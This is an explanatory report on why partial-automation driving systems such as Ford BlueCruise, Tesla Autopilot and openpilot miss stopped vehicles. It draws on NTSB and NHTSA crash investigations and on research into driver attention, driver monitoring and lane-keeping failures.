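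For the next second the software reported no vehicle, which it does when it finds nothing within 150 m. By then the Elantra was directly ahead, and the distance to it shrank from about 51 m to 19 m. A forward camera image from one second before impact shows a car in the lane about 30 m away, with what looks like a person next to it. Yet the camera software registered no threat at any point in the two seconds, and the module recorded no blockage of the camera.

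The fusion software first reported a stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact. It gave that detection a confidence of 0 on a scale of 0 to 5, and emergency braking requires a 5. Even if the score had been 5 and the car had braked hard at once, it would have slowed by only about 7 mph before the crash. The more important failure was that the software did not report the Elantra earlier, when braking could still have helped.

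The car requested a collision warning at some point in the last 0.2 seconds before the crash. Nobody knows whether the warning sounded, but it would have come too late for any driver to react.

The two seconds of data show that the car had at least a second and a half with nothing reported between it and the Elantra. The recording is too short to show whether the sensors had detected the Elantra earlier and lost it, or how long the Genesis had blocked their view.

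Speed made these problems worse. A car that brakes hard after half a second needs about 82 m to stop from 72.4 mph, compared with about 35 m from 45 mph. Ford's restriction on cruise control slowing for stationary vehicles also applies only above 65 mph. The NTSB concluded that if the car had been traveling at the speed limit, the collision avoidance systems would have been more likely to warn the driver sooner or reduce the severity of the crash.

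Ford's Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control, which reads speed limits from a map and from road signs, could have kept the speed down. But BlueCruise works without it, and drivers can set the feature to exceed the limit by up to 20 mph. The car's map still gave the limit as 55 mph, so unless the camera read one of the temporary signs, the feature would have allowed 75 mph. None of the car's recorders store whether the feature was on.

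### What the NTSB named as the causes

In both cases, the NTSB found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to respond to the stationary vehicles ahead, but it gave different reasons for that failure and different contributing factors.

In San Antonio, the Ford's driver failed to respond to the stationary Honda because they were distracted, probably by the navigation system. The NTSB attributed the distraction to the driver's overreliance on the hands-free system and disengagement from driving. It named two contributing factors. One was "the inability of the Ford vehicle's partial automation system", including its emergency braking, to detect and respond to the Honda. The other was the Honda's position, which may have been due to its driver's impairment.

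In Philadelphia, the driver failed to respond because she was distracted, probably by a phone, and impaired by alcohol, possibly with added effects from cannabis. The NTSB attributed this to her overreliance on the system and misuse of it. It listed as contributing factors her speed, about 27 mph over the limit in a work zone, and Ford's "inadequate integration" of its speed management with BlueCruise, which let her drive that fast.

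The NTSB cited the car's inability to detect a stopped vehicle only in its San Antonio finding, even though the sensor data showing that inability came from the Philadelphia crash and the San Antonio module recorded nothing. The NTSB found that the circumstances of both crashes were probably beyond what Ford's collision avoidance systems could handle at the time, so the difference between the findings doesn't mean the system did better in Philadelphia. The NTSB probably saw speed as the more important problem in that crash, and one that Ford could have prevented.

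It is hard to tell from a short list of causes what would have prevented a crash. An attentive driver might have prevented either crash, and so might a car that could recognise a stopped vehicle from 100 m away. The Chevrolet's driver narrowly avoided the Honda by quickly changing lanes.

### Sixteen crashes at emergency scenes

NHTSA opened an investigation of Autopilot in August 2021 because Teslas kept hitting vehicles that had stopped to deal with earlier crashes. Its opening notice, *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2021), lists 11 such crashes, with 17 injuries and one death. In June 2022 the agency moved from a preliminary evaluation to an engineering analysis, the second stage of a defect investigation. By then it had dropped one crash and added six, for a total of 16, the earliest of which was in Culver City.

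The second notice, NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022), reports that forward collision warning went off immediately before impact in most of these crashes, and automatic emergency braking activated in about half. Many of the cars therefore detected the obstacle, but too late to stop. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than a second before the first impact.

In the crashes with video, the emergency scene would have been visible to the driver for an average of eight seconds. A car travels about 250 m in that time at 70 mph. NHTSA had further data for 11 of the crashes. In those, all the drivers had their hands on the wheel, but none took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact.

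The agency also looked closely at a more varied set of 191 crashes. It set aside 85 because of other vehicles' actions or a lack of information. In about half of the remaining 106, the main factor seemed to be a driver who responded too little or not at all. In about a quarter, it was the use of Autopilot on roads or in weather where Tesla's manual warned of limitations.

### What was in the 956 crashes

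The investigation eventually covered 956 crashes up to August 2023 in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) categorizes them.

| What happened | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, object or person in its path | 211 | 13 |
| The Tesla lost grip, for example on a wet road, and left the road | 145 | 0 |
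| The driver disengaged the steering by accident and the car left its lane or the road | 111 | 0 |
| Excluded from the analysis | 489 | 16 |

The excluded crashes include 165 in which another vehicle was at fault, 131 with too little information and 81 that were unrelated or in which Autopilot was not fully engaged. Another 75 involved a test version of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable partial automation. The agency considered the remaining 467 crashes relevant.

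Thirteen of the 467 crashes were fatal, killing 14 people, and all 13 were frontal collisions. Nobody died in the 256 crashes in which the car left its lane or the road. According to NHTSA, the frontal crashes were often severe because when the car meets something it can't handle and the driver isn't paying attention, neither one brakes, and the car hits at full speed.

The comparison has limits. The 256 departures happened because tyres lost grip or drivers switched off the automatic steering without noticing, not because a camera lost the lane markings. The 211 frontal collisions also include moving hazards. In Warrenton, Virginia, a Model Y hit the side of an articulated lorry turning across its path, and in North Carolina another hit a child getting off a school bus. The agency does not say how many of the 211 involved something stationary.

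For 109 of the frontal collisions, NHTSA could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. It would have been visible for at least 10 seconds in 19 of them, 5 to 10 seconds in 40, 2 to 5 seconds in 42, and less than 2 seconds in 8. Few of the hazards therefore appeared suddenly, which is the hardest case for any sensor. In an overlapping set of 135 crashes, 82 per cent of the drivers either did not brake or started braking less than a second before impact.

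### Why NHTSA called it a problem of driver engagement

NHTSA concluded from these crashes that Tesla had combined a feature that could do a lot with weak measures for keeping the driver involved, not that Autopilot was bad at detecting obstacles. It described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do.

This follows fairly naturally from the SAE definition of Level 2, which would have given the agency little support for calling a missed obstacle a defect. The agency could more easily show that drivers had time to react and didn't.

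NHTSA said in 2022 that misuse does not rule out a defect, especially if the design makes that misuse foreseeable. This would apply even if Tesla argued that drivers who don't watch the road are misusing the product. The crash data supported NHTSA's position, because most of the drivers in crashes at emergency scenes had apparently met the car's requirements, such as keeping their hands on the wheel. The car's checks aren't working if a driver can pass them and still miss a fire engine for eight seconds.

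NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other manufacturers' systems. Autopilot resisted when drivers tried to steer and switched off its own steering if they persisted. The other systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed steering by themselves. The agency thought Tesla's approach could discourage people from taking part in the driving.

### The recall and what followed

On 12 December 2023, Tesla recalled every model with any version of Autopilot, about two million cars in the United States. It accepted that the system's controls might be insufficient to prevent misuse. NHTSA describes the remedy as making driver warnings more effective and reducing confusion about which mode the car was in, and mentions nothing that would improve the detection of stopped vehicles.

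NHTSA closed the investigation on 25 April 2024. The same day, it opened a new one, called a recall query, to find out whether the remedy worked and why Tesla had left some later updates out of the recall. Safety experts cited by Krisher (2024) said the agency could demand further changes, limit where Autopilot works or make Tesla disable it until it is fixed. The outcome remains unclear.

In October 2024, after four reported crashes, NHTSA opened a separate investigation into how Tesla's Full Self-Driving copes with poor visibility. It has since moved the investigation to the engineering analysis stage. NHTSA (2026) says it will assess whether the system detects that its view has deteriorated and alerts the driver early enough to respond.

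### The openpilot investigation

Owners can also add partial automation to their existing cars. The American company comma.ai sells a device that mounts on the windscreen and plugs into the car's electronics. It contains cameras and a computer that runs openpilot, which is open-source software.

On 21 September 2026, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation (PE26007) of about 30,000 comma.ai devices over five crashes. In each crash, a car with one of the devices hit a stopped or slow-moving vehicle in its own lane. Two of the crashes killed three people in total, and four injured another 11. The agency's early assessment, quoted by Lambert (2026) in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, was that openpilot "may not have adequately detected or responded to the in-lane vehicles".

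One of the fatal crashes happened in Ascension Parish, Louisiana, in February 2026, when a 2022 Toyota RAV4 hit an emergency vehicle stopped on the road. This seems to be a crash that Louisiana police had described earlier, according to IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026), a Chinese news report based on TechCrunch's coverage. Police said the vehicle was an empty, fully marked police car in the left lane with its warning lights flashing, and that two passengers in the back of the RAV4 died.

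Comma.ai had acknowledged the weakness. The company says on its website that stationary vehicles in the same lane may affect how well openpilot's cruise control performs, and that the software deliberately limits how hard it brakes. A car at 70 mph that recognises an obstacle late needs to brake hard, so the braking limit could matter even when detection works.

It is hard to say whose software missed the police car. The RAV4 was apparently running FrogPilot, a third-party modification of openpilot, and IT之家 reports that some of the other crashes may also have involved modified versions. *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (2026), an article in the Chinese motor-industry publication 汽车商业评论, explains that openpilot controls both steering and speed on some models, while on others it only steers and the factory cruise control still does the braking. In cars where openpilot only steers, a missed obstacle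 might be the carmaker's failure rather than comma.ai's.

### Was the system driving at all?

汽车商业评论 points out that a device can be switched on without controlling the car. According to Lambert, NHTSA has confirmed only that the comma.ai system was on or engaged in "multiple crashes". If it was on but not engaged, openpilot may have had no part in them.

In 2026, a Tesla ran into a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. Tech Brew's *The Tesla car crash blame game* reported that the driver blamed the car's automation, that Tesla blamed the driver, and that nobody had yet confirmed which feature was in use. NHTSA opened a special investigation. If the driver had overridden the system, as Tesla's account implies, the car was following a human's command, and the crash is not evidence of what the system could detect, even though driving into a building looks like a clear failure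 to detect an obstacle.

Autopilot often switched off less than a second before impact, so counting only crashes with the system on at impact would miss many in which it had been driving until then. NHTSA's reporting rule, the Standing General Order of 2021, avoids this by covering any crash in which a Level 2 system was in use within the 30 seconds before impact.

### Why the counts are not crash rates

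None of these totals shows how dangerous a system is. That would take a rate:

crash rate = number of crashes ÷ miles driven with the system on

Data on the miles driven with these systems are usually missing, and crashes per device or per car can be a misleading substitute. Five crashes among 30,000 comma.ai devices is one for every 6,000 devices, and 211 frontal collisions among two million Teslas is about one for every 9,600 cars. These figures don't show that openpilot is more dangerous, because the Tesla count covers more than five years during which the fleet was growing, and the two agency reviews selected their crashes differently. People who buy a $999 device to do their steering probably also use it for far more of their driving than the average Tesla owner uses Autopilot.

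Even a proper crash rate would need a suitable comparison. Drivers use partial automation mostly on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than other roads, so comparing the system with all human driving would make it look safer than it is.

The crash count is also unreliable, because the Standing General Order requires manufacturers to report only the crashes they know about. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when the NTSB contacted the company. Ford received data from both cars over the air, but it had set up those data programmes to evaluate BlueCruise, and they did not report airbag deployments. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* cites this case in asking the agency to clarify the duties of manufacturers that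 are technically able to collect such data.

Tesla's cars send crash data to the company automatically, but not after every crash. Tesla mostly receives data from crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and airbags go off in only 18 per cent of the crashes that US police record. A damaged antenna or a missing phone signal can also stop a report from getting through. Most of the other manufacturers that NHTSA asked relied mainly on customers to report crashes. A company that collects data automatically will therefore report more crashes than one that waits for complaints, even if its cars are equally safe.

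Between 2016 and August 2021, federal investigators sent teams to 31 crashes involving partial automation, 25 of which involved Autopilot, according to Fortune (2021). That share is hard to interpret because it may partly reflect Tesla's design, but also its large number of cars, its data collection and the publicity its crashes attract. NHTSA relied on the circumstances of each crash, such as how long the hazard had been visible, and avoided comparing Tesla with other companies by the number of reports.

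NHTSA (2025) opened an audit of Tesla's reporting because some reports arrived late. Tesla attributed the delays to a data collection fault that it said it had fixed.

Even when investigators learn of a crash, they may have no record of what the car's driver assistance detected or did. US rules on event recorders cover basic data such as speed and braking, but do not require cars to record this information. In March 2026, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require all new cars with partial automation to record it and to notify their manufacturer automatically after a serious crash.

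## Why can the driver not be counted on to catch the missed obstacle?

When a car with partial automation drives into a stopped vehicle, the usual defence is that the driver was required to watch the road. NTSB quotes Ford's manual for the Mach-E: "You are responsible for keeping your eyes on the road at all times." Many specialists also focus first on the driver. In a survey covered in Reuters' *Misuse of driver-assistance systems biggest risk to road safety, survey finds* (2026), transport specialists ranked misuse of driver assistance and distraction by in-car features above mechanical problems as risks to road safety.

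The defence is right that catching the obstacle was the driver's job, but it depends on an ordinary person being able to do that job. Psychologists had reasons to doubt this decades before anyone sold a car that steers itself.

### Watching a machine that rarely fails

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argues that designers of industrial plants automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. The operator also has to check a system that engineers installed because it does the job better than a person.

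People are bad at watching for rare failures. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. She concluded that watching for unlikely faults is "humanly impossible" and that an automatic alarm has to do it. But then someone has to notice when the alarm fails, and operators stop checking a system that has worked well for a long time.

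The half-hour limit may not apply to drivers, because more happens on a motorway than on a control panel. But stopped cars in the driver's own lane are very rare, and people tend to miss rare things. The NTSB cites laboratory studies in which people watched short clips of driving. When half the clips contained a hazard, viewers needed only a quarter to half a second of footage to spot it 80 per cent of the time. When only 1 per cent of clips contained one, viewers missed sudden, obvious hazards in 57 per cent of trials.

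Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested how well people notice when automation fails. Forty people spent four half-hour sessions on a simple flight simulator, steering and managing fuel by hand while an automatic routine checked for malfunctions. The routine's reliability either stayed constant or switched between low and high every ten minutes. People were much worse at catching its failures when its reliability stayed constant. Most drivers would describe a good cruise control as having that same constant reliability.

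Taking over is also difficult because the driver has to know what is happening around the car. Bainbridge noted that plant operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to act at once has very little information. In a car, this knowledge is part of *situational awareness*, which means perceiving what is around, understanding it and foreseeing what it will do. A driver who looks up from a phone has a second or two to rebuild it.

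### Why good braking teaches the wrong lesson

*Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) introduced the standard terms for the ways people go wrong with automation. *Misuse* is relying on automation too much, which leads people to monitor it poorly or make biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglecting a useful system, commonly because of false alarms. *Abuse* is automating functions without enough regard for how well the human will perform afterward. A carmaker that stops its cars from braking for bridges by having them ignore stationary objects reduces the risk of disuse but may encourage misuse.

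Drivers can come to overrely on a system by learning sensibly from experience, although the word "misuse" suggests they have been foolish. Suppose, for illustration, that a driver has watched the car slow for 3,000 vehicles without a failure. By a common statistical rule of thumb, the driver can be 95 per cent confident that the car fails less than once in 1,000 such cases.

Nearly all of the vehicles in those 3,000 successes were moving when the sensors first detected them, so the successes are almost no evidence of how the system will handle a vehicle that was already standing still. Ford's cruise control ignores stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph. To the driver, however, either kind of vehicle looks like a car ahead that the system needs to slow down for. The driver may even have seen the system stop for stationary cars at lower speeds.

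The NTSB similarly describes drivers learning from experience to trust the system in certain situations, such as on a straight road with little traffic. The San Antonio crash happened on such a road. Investigators found evidence that the driver understood what BlueCruise could and couldn't do, so better instructions would probably not have been enough to prevent the crash.

A driver who sees the obstacle may still fail to avoid it. The NTSB cites work by Victor and colleagues (2018) on drivers who detect a hazard ahead but expect the car to deal with it.

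### What drivers do after a few weeks

Several studies have followed drivers on real roads. In one, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025), people drove a Volvo S90 for four weeks. Its partial automation, Pilot Assist, requires hands on the wheel. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body that insurers fund, ran the study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

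The 29 volunteers ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more often with Pilot Assist on than when driving unassisted, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024). Of the three groups, which used different software versions, the first two became more distracted in the second half of the month. The third was distracted more than 30 per cent of the time throughout. That group had updated attention reminders, but the researchers had also started recruiting people who drove a lot on motorways, so the comparison can't show whether the update helped.

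IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that in an earlier study, drivers who had used Pilot Assist for a month were more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually. Adding automatic steering had a larger effect than adaptive cruise control alone. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, uses the cruise control in her Subaru but avoids lane centring because "I will get distracted," as she said in her *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes* (2026).

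In *Finding windows of opportunity* (2025), Mueller, Gershon and colleagues followed 14 people new to partial automation as they drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. The drivers covered just over 12,000 miles on Autopilot and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles. On average they responded within about three seconds, usually by nudging the wheel.

Between the first week and the fourth, initial reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26 per cent, while escalations to more serious warnings fell by 64 per cent. The drivers had learned the timing of the alerts, and around them they looked away, did other things and took both hands off the wheel more often than before. Bainbridge had described something similar in industrial plants. Managers made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but the operators wrote down the numbers without noticing what they were.

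New users may be more careful than usual at first. The AAA Foundation's *A multi method approach to understanding drivers experiences and behavior under partial vehicle automation* reports that drivers in an experiment showed signs of a higher workload with partial automation than without it, perhaps because they were paying more attention to the road. After six to eight weeks of practice, they paid less attention on undemanding roads.

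These samples are small, and a driver who is eating may still see a stopped lorry. Looking away from the road is more dangerous, and doing so for two seconds doubles the risk of a crash or near-crash, according to IIHS's *Study shows police reports undercount cellphone use before crashes* (2026).

### How far away must the driver notice?

NTSB cites a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens (2007) in which a hazard appeared about 2.5 seconds ahead just as drivers looked back at the road. Those who had looked inside the car for less than 1.1 seconds took 1.5 seconds on average to respond, and none crashed. After glances of more than 1.6 seconds, drivers took 2 seconds to respond and crashed more often. Everyone in the study was driving manually, so drivers relying on automation may well be slower.

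At the 74.7 mph of the San Antonio crash, with hard braking at 8 m/s², the response time makes a large difference.

| Who brakes | Delay before braking | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|---|
| The car | 0.5 s | 86 m |
| A driver after a short glance away | 1.5 s | 120 m |
| A driver after a long glance away | 2 s | 137 m |

The driver is the backup for the car's sensors, but has to notice the obstacle from further away than the sensors do. The driver also gets no prompt, because a system that hasn't detected an obstacle can't warn about it. Bainbridge thought automatic systems should fail obviously, but this failure looks like normal driving until the crash.

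She also held that failures developing within a few seconds and without warning need a reliable automatic response, and that if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process. In hands-free driving at 75 mph, a failure is that sudden for a driver who has looked away, but less so for one who is watching, since the Honda in San Antonio was in the line of sight for about 12 seconds.

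### The last five seconds in San Antonio

The Ford's monitoring camera recorded where its driver was looking, in steps of 0.2 seconds. The distances below assume a steady 74.7 mph.

| Seconds before impact | Driver looking at | Duration | Distance to the Honda at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Navigation screen | 1.4 s | 167 m |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | 0.4 s | 120 m |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Navigation screen | 1.6 s | 107 m |
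| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | 0.4 s | 53 m |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Navigation screen | 1.0 s | 40 m |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road | 0.2 s | 7 m |

He looked at the road for 1.0 second in total. (Elsewhere in its report NTSB puts the total at 0.4 seconds, apparently confusing it with the longest single glance.)

The first of these glances was his last real chance to stop. If he had recognised the Honda as soon as he looked up and braked hard 1.5 seconds later, he would have stopped just short of it. With a 2-second response, he would have hit it at about 36 mph. By the second glance, braking would have made little difference, although he might still have swerved. To use the first glance, he would have had to work out within 0.4 seconds, at night and from 120 m away, that the vehicle ahead was not moving.

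Ford's system classed him as attentive throughout those five seconds, with medium to high confidence. It alerts the driver after five uninterrupted seconds of looking away, but any look at the road of at least 0.2 seconds restarts the timer, and each of his three glances at the road did so. Each of his glances at the screen was shorter than the 2-second maximum in NHTSA's guidelines for in-car devices.

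The system had alerted him twice, 29 and 8 seconds before impact, each time after he had looked away for at least 5 seconds. NTSB calculates that he spent 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds looking away. The Honda was about 267 m ahead at the second alert. He presumably looked up, since there is no record of the warnings escalating, but within 3 seconds he was looking at the screen again.

He later told Ford that he was "definitely paying attention to the road". He may have believed it, because someone who keeps glancing up can easily feel attentive.

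### Hands on the wheel, eyes on the road

Driver monitoring mostly relies on one of two measurements. The older method uses a sensor to detect the torque, or turning force, the driver applies to the steering wheel. In the hands-required version of BlueCruise, the first warning appears after 15 seconds without torque.

Torque on the steering wheel is a poor measure of attention. A driver can nudge the wheel while reading a message, and a hand that rests on it without moving may not register. In about half the alerts in the Tesla study, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel. Before the fatal Autopilot crash in Williston, Florida, in 2016, the system had been on for 37 minutes and had detected torque for 25 seconds of that time. Some drivers hang a weight on the wheel to imitate a hand, and IIHS now tests whether this works.

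Gaze tracking uses a camera aimed at the driver's face. Ford's software estimates where the driver's eyes and head are pointing and assigns that direction to a zone, such as the windscreen, the instruments or the central screen. It treats the driver as attentive only when the zone is the windscreen. If the driver ignores the first alert, the system adds more insistent sounds and vibration, and finally brakes to about 6 mph or a stop.

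A camera that tracks the driver's eyes comes much closer to measuring attention, but it records where the eyes point, which is not always what the driver sees. In the Philadelphia crash, the system recorded the driver as looking ahead for all of the last five seconds, but an image from two seconds before impact shows her holding what looks like a phone at the top of the steering wheel.

NTSB investigators tried to reproduce this in another Mach-E. They matched the seat, the wheel and the position of the driver's arms, then had a test driver look at a phone held on top of the wheel, first upright and then sideways. Both times the system classed the driver as looking through the windscreen. The camera sits on the steering column facing the driver, so it can't see what is between the top of the wheel and the windscreen. When the test driver looked at the top of the wheel without a phone, the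 system correctly classed the driver as looking at the instruments.

The test involved one person, who was three inches taller than the driver in the crash. It can't prove what the driver was doing, but it shows that she could have used a phone in that position without getting an alert. Alcohol had also impaired her, but Ford designed the system to detect only distraction.

Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, has stricter criteria for its top ratings.

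| | Ford Mach-E, 2022 | Euro NCAP criteria, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 s | Alert after 3 s |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Detected at 10 s in total within 30 s |
| Look ahead that restarts the count | 0.2 s | 2 s, for repeated short looks |
| Phone at the top of the wheel | Counted as looking ahead | Detected as phone use |

The 2025 criteria are newer than the car, so Ford did not break them, but they show what is feasible now. Under the 3-second rule, the second alert in San Antonio would have come at least 10 seconds before impact instead of 8. The driver's total time looking away was also well over the 10-second limit. But that count restarts if the driver looks at the road for two seconds, and NTSB does not report whether he did so between the two alerts.

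The European Union has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026. The United States has no equivalent standard. In March 2026, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require monitoring that adds up short glances and can distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone.

### Does better monitoring help?

Reminders change what drivers do, and Alexandra Mueller, who led the Tesla study, told IIHS that escalating reminders that combine different kinds of signal are "very effective" at this. But in her data, some drivers learned to satisfy the system and then went back to what they had been doing. Gaze tracking should be harder to satisfy this way, especially if it counts short glances, though drivers will probably adapt to that too.

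Carmakers can also design the steering to keep drivers involved. NTSB cites research by Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura (2024) on systems that let the driver share the steering. These systems hold the lane less precisely, and drivers stay more engaged because they can feel the imperfection. Hands-free systems can't use this approach because it works only when drivers have their hands on the wheel.

The evidence on crashes is weaker. Homendy cites a 2024 IIHS study that did not find lower crash rates in cars with partial automation, whereas she notes that forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking together halved rear-end crashes. In Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work*, Jessica Jermakian, a senior vice president at IIHS, said of adaptive cruise control and lane centring, "We don't see a benefit from that type of technology". These findings cover partial automation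 as a whole, so they can't show whether cars with better monitoring crash less. For now, the case for stricter monitoring rests on how drivers behave and on individual crashes.

### The drivers who do brake

Defenders of partial automation can fairly object that crash records can't show how often drivers fail, because they leave out the drivers who notice a stopped car and brake in time. Suppose that cars fail to detect 100,000 stopped vehicles and that drivers brake in time for all but 100 of them. Investigators would study 100 crashes and find that the driver failed in every one, even though drivers had succeeded 99.9 per cent of the time.

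People driving without automation do not watch the road perfectly either. In the IIHS phone study, drivers who had signed up for safe-driving apps were using their phones in the 30 seconds before 7 to 8 per cent of crashes, while police recorded phone use in less than 1 per cent. IIHS has found no safety benefit from partial automation, but that does not mean it found harm.

The objection is strong against the claim that drivers usually miss what the car misses, but weaker as a defence of relying on drivers. The Tesla drivers, for instance, responded promptly to a warning, and the system gives no warning about a stopped car it hasn't detected. The cases in San Antonio and Philadelphia, where drivers swerved around stopped cars, also don't settle whether drivers using automation can be relied on. The San Antonio driver was controlling her own speed in a car without cruise control, and there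 is no sign that the Philadelphia driver was using automation.

What matters for safety is the product of two failure rates:

crashes = stopped vehicles encountered × share the car misses × share of those the driver also misses

Drivers pay less attention to a system that seldom fails, so they catch a smaller share of its misses. Suppose an improved system misses 100 stopped vehicles where the old one missed 1,000, but drivers now fail to catch 5 per cent of the misses instead of 1 per cent. Crashes fall from 10 to 5, which is a worthwhile improvement but much smaller than the tenfold drop in misses. Calculating the real effect requires recordings of ordinary driving that include the occasions when the driver braked in time.

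## How does missing an obstacle differ from losing the lane?

Drivers will probably see lane assist fail many times before they see their car miss a stopped lorry. AAA's *ADA Traffic Jam Evaluation* (2025), a road test by the American motorists' association, covers 1,708 miles of mostly heavy Los Angeles traffic in five new cars with partial automation. The test drivers noted poor lane centring 151 times, or once every 11 miles, and had to take over in 110 of those cases. They noted inadequate braking 43 times, or once every 40 miles. (The most common problem, with 199 cases, was a poor response to vehicles cutting in.)

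People mostly tolerate these lapses in steering, although a car that leaves its lane at speed can also kill.

### Where lane assist loses the lane

A lane camera needs contrast to tell paint from road. Worn paint and pale concrete reduce the contrast, low sun washes out the image, and spray or snow hides the lines. At merges and exits, the line on one side may disappear or lead away from the lane. Road works can leave old lines visible beside new ones.

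Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used recordings from more than 60 car models in *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles*. On nearly straight roads with clear markings, the cars stayed within 0.2 m of the lane centre. The most common factors in the recorded failures were faded markings, low contrast and sharp curves. The researchers selected the failure recordings because the car strayed more than 0.25 m from the centre or its lane steering switched off, so the counts show which conditions accompany failures but not how often lane assist fails.

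On a pale road with white lines, one car moved 0.4 m to the right and then 0.8 m to the left as a large lorry passed on its left, and the driver had to take over. At a merge, a Hyundai Ioniq 5 drifted 0.4 m and then switched off its lane steering, even though it had detected the lines clearly. A Ford Mach-E stayed centred where a lane split off, perhaps because its software followed the line that did not change.

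Sharp curves cause trouble even when the camera finds both lines. Carmakers limit how hard and how quickly the system can turn the wheel, and an Ioniq 5 drifted 1.2 m towards the outside of a sharp bend, probably for this reason. Wang and colleagues derive how quickly the steering force has to build up as a car enters a bend at constant speed:

rate of build-up ∝ speed³ × change in curvature per metre

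Taking the same bend at 60 mph instead of 50 mph requires the sideways force to build up 73 per cent faster. In a statistical model, the risk of drifting rises markedly on bends with a radius below about 170 m, and reliability typically declines above about 61 mph. *OpenLKA* (2025), which describes the dataset, reports that cars also often leave their lane, or lane steering switches off, at junctions.

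According to the NTSB, a work zone alone does not switch off Ford's hands-free BlueCruise, although closed or narrowed lanes usually do.

Hills are a less obvious problem for lane assist. The crest hides the lane markings beyond it. IIHS (2018) tested five cars on three hills and on three curves with radii of roughly 400 to 600 m.

| Car | Crossed the line on curves | Steering switched off on curves | Crossed the line on hills | Steering switched off on hills |
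|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW 5 Series | 3 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 6 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Mercedes-Benz E-Class | 2 of 17 | 1 of 17 | 1 of 18 | 1 of 18 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 0 of 18 | 0 of 18 | 0 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Tesla Model S | 1 of 18 | 0 of 18 | 12 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Volvo S90 | 8 of 17 | 0 of 17 | 2 of 16 | 4 of 16 |

The BMW and the Model S, both old cars by now, failed in different ways. The BMW's steering often switched itself off. The Model S kept steering, but it swerved left and right as it searched for the lane and rarely warned the driver to take over.

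Newer systems do better on some roads. In AAA's 2025 test, the two hands-free systems, which work only on mapped motorways, had a lane-centring problem every 23 miles, compared with every 8 miles for the three that require hands on the wheel.

### Can the system tell that it has failed?

A motorway lane should have a line on each side. If the camera finds only one, the software can detect a problem without identifying the cause. BlueCruise relies on this check, and keeps running only while markings are visible on both sides.

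An empty lane, by contrast, is normal. Software that misses a stopped lorry produces the same output as it would on a clear road, so it detects no fault. In Philadelphia, the Ford's software reported no vehicle ahead for one second while the stopped Elantra was directly in front of the car.

Sometimes a system detects an obstacle and then loses it. IIHS engineer Jessica Jermakian was driving the Mercedes at about 55 mph when the car briefly detected a pickup truck stopped at a traffic light, lost it and continued at speed until she braked. Software could treat such a disappearance as a sign that its detection may be wrong, since a truck straight ahead doesn't vanish, but there is no such sign when it never detects the object at all.

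A car can also sometimes detect that its sensors are impaired. When Stowe and colleagues tested a car with degraded sensors, its features sometimes shut down, sometimes performed worse and sometimes worked normally. A shutdown alerts the driver to poor visibility but not to an obstacle ahead.

Lane assist can also fail without warning. Wang and colleagues found that when a line disappears at a merge, some cars' software misidentifies another line as the missing one. The software still has a line to follow, so nothing triggers a fault report. In this case, losing the lane is as hard for the system to detect as missing an obstacle.

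### What does the driver see on the dashboard?

Cars with lane assist usually show on the dashboard whether they have detected the lane markings. In *Silence Is Not Assurance*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) checked this display against about 11 hours of driving in 13 models from Toyota (including Lexus), Hyundai and Honda.

Carmakers don't reveal what their cameras detect, so the researchers used three signals for each second of driving: the displayed status, the confidence of a separate windscreen camera, and how hard the driver turned the wheel. They assumed that any of these could be wrong, and used a statistical model to estimate from the pattern of agreement among them when the markings were really hard to detect and how often each signal was right.

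The display reported a lost lane in only an estimated 47 per cent of the seconds when the markings were hard to detect. In half of the episodes in which the separate camera had low confidence for at least two seconds, the display never reported a problem. That share was 50 per cent for Toyota and 54 per cent for Hyundai, but only 10 per cent for the one Honda model. More complete reporting therefore seems possible, although the cars were driven on different roads.

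The display also gave many false alarms. The markings were hard to detect in only 13 per cent of seconds, and the display wrongly reported a lost lane in 16 per cent of the others. As a result, only 30 per cent of its "not detected" reports were correct, and a driver could easily learn to ignore them.

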